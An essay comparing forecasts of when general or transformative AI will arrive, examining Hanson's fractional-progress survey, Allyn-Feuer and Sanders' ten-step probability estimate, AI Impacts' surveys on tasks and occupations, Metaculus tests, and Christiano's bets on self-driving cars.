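In AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, Asya Bergal reduced the answers to a single date by assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. This puts human-level AI 372 years after 2020, in 2392. Melanie Mitchell's answer on analogical reasoning, taken alone, gives the same date.

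The answers give no reason to prefer the median over other rules for dating general AI. If general AI needed every subfield, the answers would imply a date around the year 6000, when machines would learn to explain themselves, the last skill they would master. Hanson thought a broad system would need human-level ability in most subfields, and so would probably take longer than two to four centuries. His list also depends on whom he happened to meet, and it includes two people's answers for constraint satisfaction but none for driving.

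In 2016 AI Impacts asked a larger group of machine-learning researchers a similar question, and the same method gave a median of 36 years from 2020, a tenth of Hanson's figure. Experience explains part of the difference. Answers from the eight people who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield implied 142 years, while answers from those with less than ten years implied 24. Newcomers had seen only the recent, faster years, and two-thirds of all respondents said that progress was accelerating. The answers were also inconsistent, because people who answered for machine learning as a whole implied 32 years and people who answered for a narrow part of it implied 44, although the whole cannot be finished before its parts.

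Linear progress is a strange assumption when a field's resources are growing exponentially. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance to human level, and the distance covered doubles every five years, it will get there in about 22 years, rather than the 380 that linear progress implies. Most of Hanson's experts hadn't noticed this kind of acceleration, but the computing power available to AI researchers had grown about a thousandfold in the twenty years they were judging. Continuing at "the same pace" for 372 years would mean another 18 or 19 thousandfold increases, or about 10⁵⁶ times as much computing power. A more careful version of this calculation ends with single training runs of around 10⁷⁶ operations, compared with Davidson's best guess of 10³⁶ for automating all cognitive tasks.

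Hanson has suggested that better hardware lets researchers discover better algorithms. He therefore can't easily answer, as others could, that AI lacks ideas rather than computing power, and that the pace of new ideas doesn't depend on hardware.

Several of the estimates now look much too low. At one percentage point a year, language processing would have gone from 20% in 2013 to 33% in 2026, but programs that translate, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject seem to put the field more than a third of the way there. In the early 2020s one critic gave an OpenAI model ten letter puzzles of the kind Mitchell used to study analogies, and it got nine right. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counts explaining a program's moves in a computer game as something AI achieved in 2022, only five years after Hanson's expert on explanation put the field's progress at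 under 0.5%.

Of the low estimates, the one for robotic grasping has held up best. General models now control simulated arms better than most specialised systems do, so grasping has probably gained more than another 1%, but nobody has published a good success rate for robots in unfamiliar homes. The survey was therefore badly wrong about its typical subfield but may have been less wrong about its slowest ones, which matter most for a general AI that must do physical work.

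### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders broke the problem into steps instead of skills. They listed what must happen for AI to do most human work for less than $25 an hour by 2043, and estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI systems can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
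| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Companies build enough chips and power stations | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% | 0.7% |
| Advanced AI doesn't itself cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Economic depressions don't stop it | 95% | 0.4% |

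The number of skills doesn't appear in this table. The definition covers driving and plumbing, which is why the fourth step requires robots. The definition also accounts for much of the low result. Without the steps on running costs, robots and mass production, the other seven figures multiply to about 9%. This is only a rough check, because governments might react differently to a machine that was clever but expensive. Still, 9% is close to the bottom of the range the contest's judges had given, roughly 10% to 45%.

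Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If all ten steps were equally likely, each would need a probability of about 79% for the product to reach 10%. They considered two ways this method can go wrong. One is ignoring alternative routes to the goal, which they say they avoided by choosing steps general enough to apply to almost any route. The other is using the ordinary probability of each step instead of its probability given that the earlier steps succeeded. They say they avoided this too, for example by assuming that a world close to general AI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but would also face a higher risk of war.

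A critic who discussed the estimate with them online couldn't tell what the 60% for algorithms meant, because the evidence for it covered all the ways complicated projects fail, and later steps covered some of the same failures again. Sanders replied that there was a 40% chance of having no algorithms by 2043 that could learn nearly any human task "with realistic amounts of time and compute". That clarifies the figure but makes the overlap look worse, since learning time and computing cost have their own steps. Anyone who lowers the first figure because training might be slow or expensive, and then lowers the second and third for the same reason, is counting the same problem twice.

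The critic also compared the method to a mistake about sums. If five independent quantities each follow a bell curve, their total is above average half the time, although all five are above average only one time in 32. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for disappointing chips. Sanders answered that he and his co-author had multiplied conditional probabilities. This is the right way to handle steps that depend on each other, but it doesn't help if a step isn't strictly necessary. The critic later withdrew part of the objection, because the cost step already allows good software to compensate for poor hardware.

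They disagreed most about learning. The critic argued that people can learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and that a company could run thousands of copies of an AI system at once, so twenty years should be plenty. Sanders thought real-world practice would still be slow, and that if the algorithms arrived only in 2038, there would be just a few years left to train them. He struggled to imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor by mass trial and error on children. But he also suggested that AI could get around this by first becoming excellent at AI research and then finding better ways to learn everything else. He said he was fairly open to raising the 40%.

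Nobody can score the forecast until 2043, but the authors offer records of earlier predictions, and Sanders has done well in several forecasting tournaments. One of Allyn-Feuer's examples is less convincing than he suggests. He counts as correct his 2016 prediction that Level 4 cars would not be on the market, or close to it, by 2021, but Waymo's Phoenix service, open to the public since 2020, was Level 4. The service was small and in one place, so he may still have been right about what most people had in mind.

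### All tasks and all occupations

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run a large survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when general AI will arrive, using two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

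AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the newest round of the survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, the respondents gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2042 and a 50% chance of every occupation being automated by 2098. Every earlier round had a similar gap.

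| Survey | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

This is hard to defend, because an occupation consists of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do all the tasks in a nurse's job, a judge's job and every other job. The inclusion argument applies here as it does to driving, so the second date can't be later than the first. The median answers put it more than half a century later.

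AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, so no one necessarily contradicted himself. But with hundreds of researchers in each round, it's unlikely that one group happened to be so much more pessimistic four times in a row. If each person had answered both questions without noticing the connection, many would probably have given inconsistent dates.

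Workers have to combine tasks as well as do each one, as Hanson says of software, but "every task" ought to include combining them, since that is also something workers do. Another possible explanation for the gap is that people asked about occupations thought about when employers would actually replace their staff, which takes longer, even though the definition requires only that the machines could be built. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large but think differences in definition and wording may contribute.

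The order of the questions may also matter. Alexander notes that in 2016 the question about all occupations came last, after questions about particular ones. After estimating dates for several jobs, a person may well think of the hardest job, while someone who reads "every task" with no examples may picture a fairly typical task. In that case the occupation date would be closer to a true maximum, and the task date closer to a percentile.

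The 2023 answers fit this explanation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that round's 2,778 responses, which together gave a 10% chance that all tasks could be automated by 2027 and all occupations by 2037. That gap is only ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. The two groups roughly agreed about how soon full automation could happen, and differed mostly about how long the last part would take.

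In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) handles the problem by analysing the tasks and occupations questions together. His combined forecast from the same 2023 data gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That is a fairer summary than either median alone, but combining two inconsistent answers doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Respondents were inconsistent about single skills too, so the inconsistency doesn't come only from how people add skills together. In 2016, those asked when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying unfamiliar images said 2020, while those asked how likely AI was to do it by 2026 said 50%.

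They were also poor at predicting which skills would come first. In 2016 AI Impacts asked about 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a school essay. In 2023 Alexander counted six that AI had reached earlier than expected and six that were late, including some it still hadn't reached, and this even split looked like good judgement. But a mostly new panel had answered the same questions in 2022, and AI reached nine of the milestones earlier than that panel expected, including some it had already reached before the panel was asked. The correlation between the order the 2022 panel expected and the order in which AI succeeded was only 0.1 to 0.2.

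The 2016 respondents expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and to prove theorems fit for a top journal by 2066. Six years later, the expected dates were 2027 and 2037. The gap had shrunk from about 45 years to ten, mainly because respondents expected the mathematics much sooner. The question about all occupations requires them to identify the last of several thousand skills that machines will master, and people who can be that wrong about the order of two skills have little chance of doing so.

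The newest figures also have limits. Portfolio reports that about 10% of the invited researchers took part, and that the sample probably includes too few from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when they came out and predate most of the progress on freelance projects and unfamiliar games.

### Two tests on Metaculus

On the forecasting website Metaculus, thousands of people have predicted when AI will pass two sets of tests. Each question lists what a system must do, which avoids some of the vagueness of "every task". The site combines the predictions and gives more weight to people who have been right before.

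Alexander describes the easier question, on "weakly general AI", as requiring a system to do well on the SAT (the American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. The harder question, on the "first general AI system", requires it to build a Lego model, get through the interviews that programmers face when applying for jobs, and handle questions in any field that would test an expert. Both also require the system to explain its choices and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person.

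In late July 2026, Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for the easier test and October 2032 for the harder one. The harder test adds physical work, in the form of a Lego set, but that is only one of the differences that could explain the four-year gap. It also replaces a school exam with expert knowledge and adds programming. Programming has been one of the fastest skills to advance, so it probably explains little of the gap. The Lego set may explain much of it, but two dates aren't enough to measure its effect. That would take a third question, identical to the harder one but without the Lego set.

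Some of the expected wait may be for someone to run all the tests, rather than for AI to become able to pass them. Language models have done well on exams like the SAT for years, yet forecasters still expected to wait two more years for the easier test. One of the site's best forecasters told the others that he was less worried about whether an AI system could pass every test than about whether anyone would give them all to one system.

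The forecasts used to change a lot. The one for the easier test started at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3, and then went back up. It dropped sharply again around April 2022, when Google published its language model PaLM. A month later DeepMind described Gato, a single network that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a real robot arm. Alexander calculated in 2023 that if that year's forecast was right, the one from three years earlier had been wrong by 25 years. The dates have been steadier since then, and are still in the late 2020s or early 2030s, as they were in 2022.

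According to Alexander, the two forecasts have also mostly moved together, which suggests that people change their minds about AI in general rather than about Lego or exams. In another Metaculus question, forecasters expected only one to five years between AI that passes these tests and AI that beats people at everything. They were assuming that the last skills would arrive soon after the typical ones, while the surveyed researchers who gave dates for all occupations were assuming a very long gap.

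### Christiano's bets on ten cities

In early 2016 Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen similar bets, because nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him. He reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too sure that present limitations will last. He did not count skills or extrapolate a trend to reach his forecast.

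That April he put the chance at 60%. By 2018 his estimate had fallen below 50%, and in July 2023 he lost the bet. Phoenix was the only clear success, and he said the first service there that might have met his terms began in 2022. A reader pointed out that Cruise was running or planning services in eight cities, but others replied that waiting lists and night-only hours ruled most of them out. In San Francisco, some Cruise customers could ride in only half the city, and only between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m.

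Christiano later decided that he should have said 30–40% in 2016. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he thought he had given too little weight to experts who know about obstacles they can't easily describe. But he also thought that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. His dozen lost bets amount to one wrong forecast, because they all depended on nearly the same event, which he had considered only a little more likely than not.

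Waymo passed ten cities between February and November 2026, about three years late. In 2023 Christiano had given a new median forecast of two and a half years, or early 2026, for services in ten of the country's 50 largest cities. He seems to have been off by less than a year, although the 15 metropolitan areas Waymo now serves aren't quite the same as large cities. Some of the original bets also required cars to cover more than half of the commutes in each city, after allowing for days of bad weather. It is harder to judge whether Waymo has met that condition, particularly now that it has stopped using freeways.

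In the same post, Christiano gave a 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033, meaning systems with as much economic effect as cheap simulations of any human expert. Brooks had argued that general AI could not come soon because self-driving cars would take so long. Christiano's own deadline for self-driving cars had just passed unmet, yet the odds he gave general AI over the next ten years were close to those he now thought he should have given self-driving cars in 2016. He said the loss had made him more cautious, but not enough to go below 30%.

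Christiano saw one important difference between the two forecasts. People working on self-driving cars told him in 2016 that he was too optimistic, and they were right, whereas in 2023 the general AI researchers he most respected thought a 30% chance by 2033 was too low. Their view deserves some weight because they know the work best. But he chose them partly for their past forecasts, and the much broader group that AI Impacts surveyed that year didn't expect an even chance of machines doing every task until 2047.
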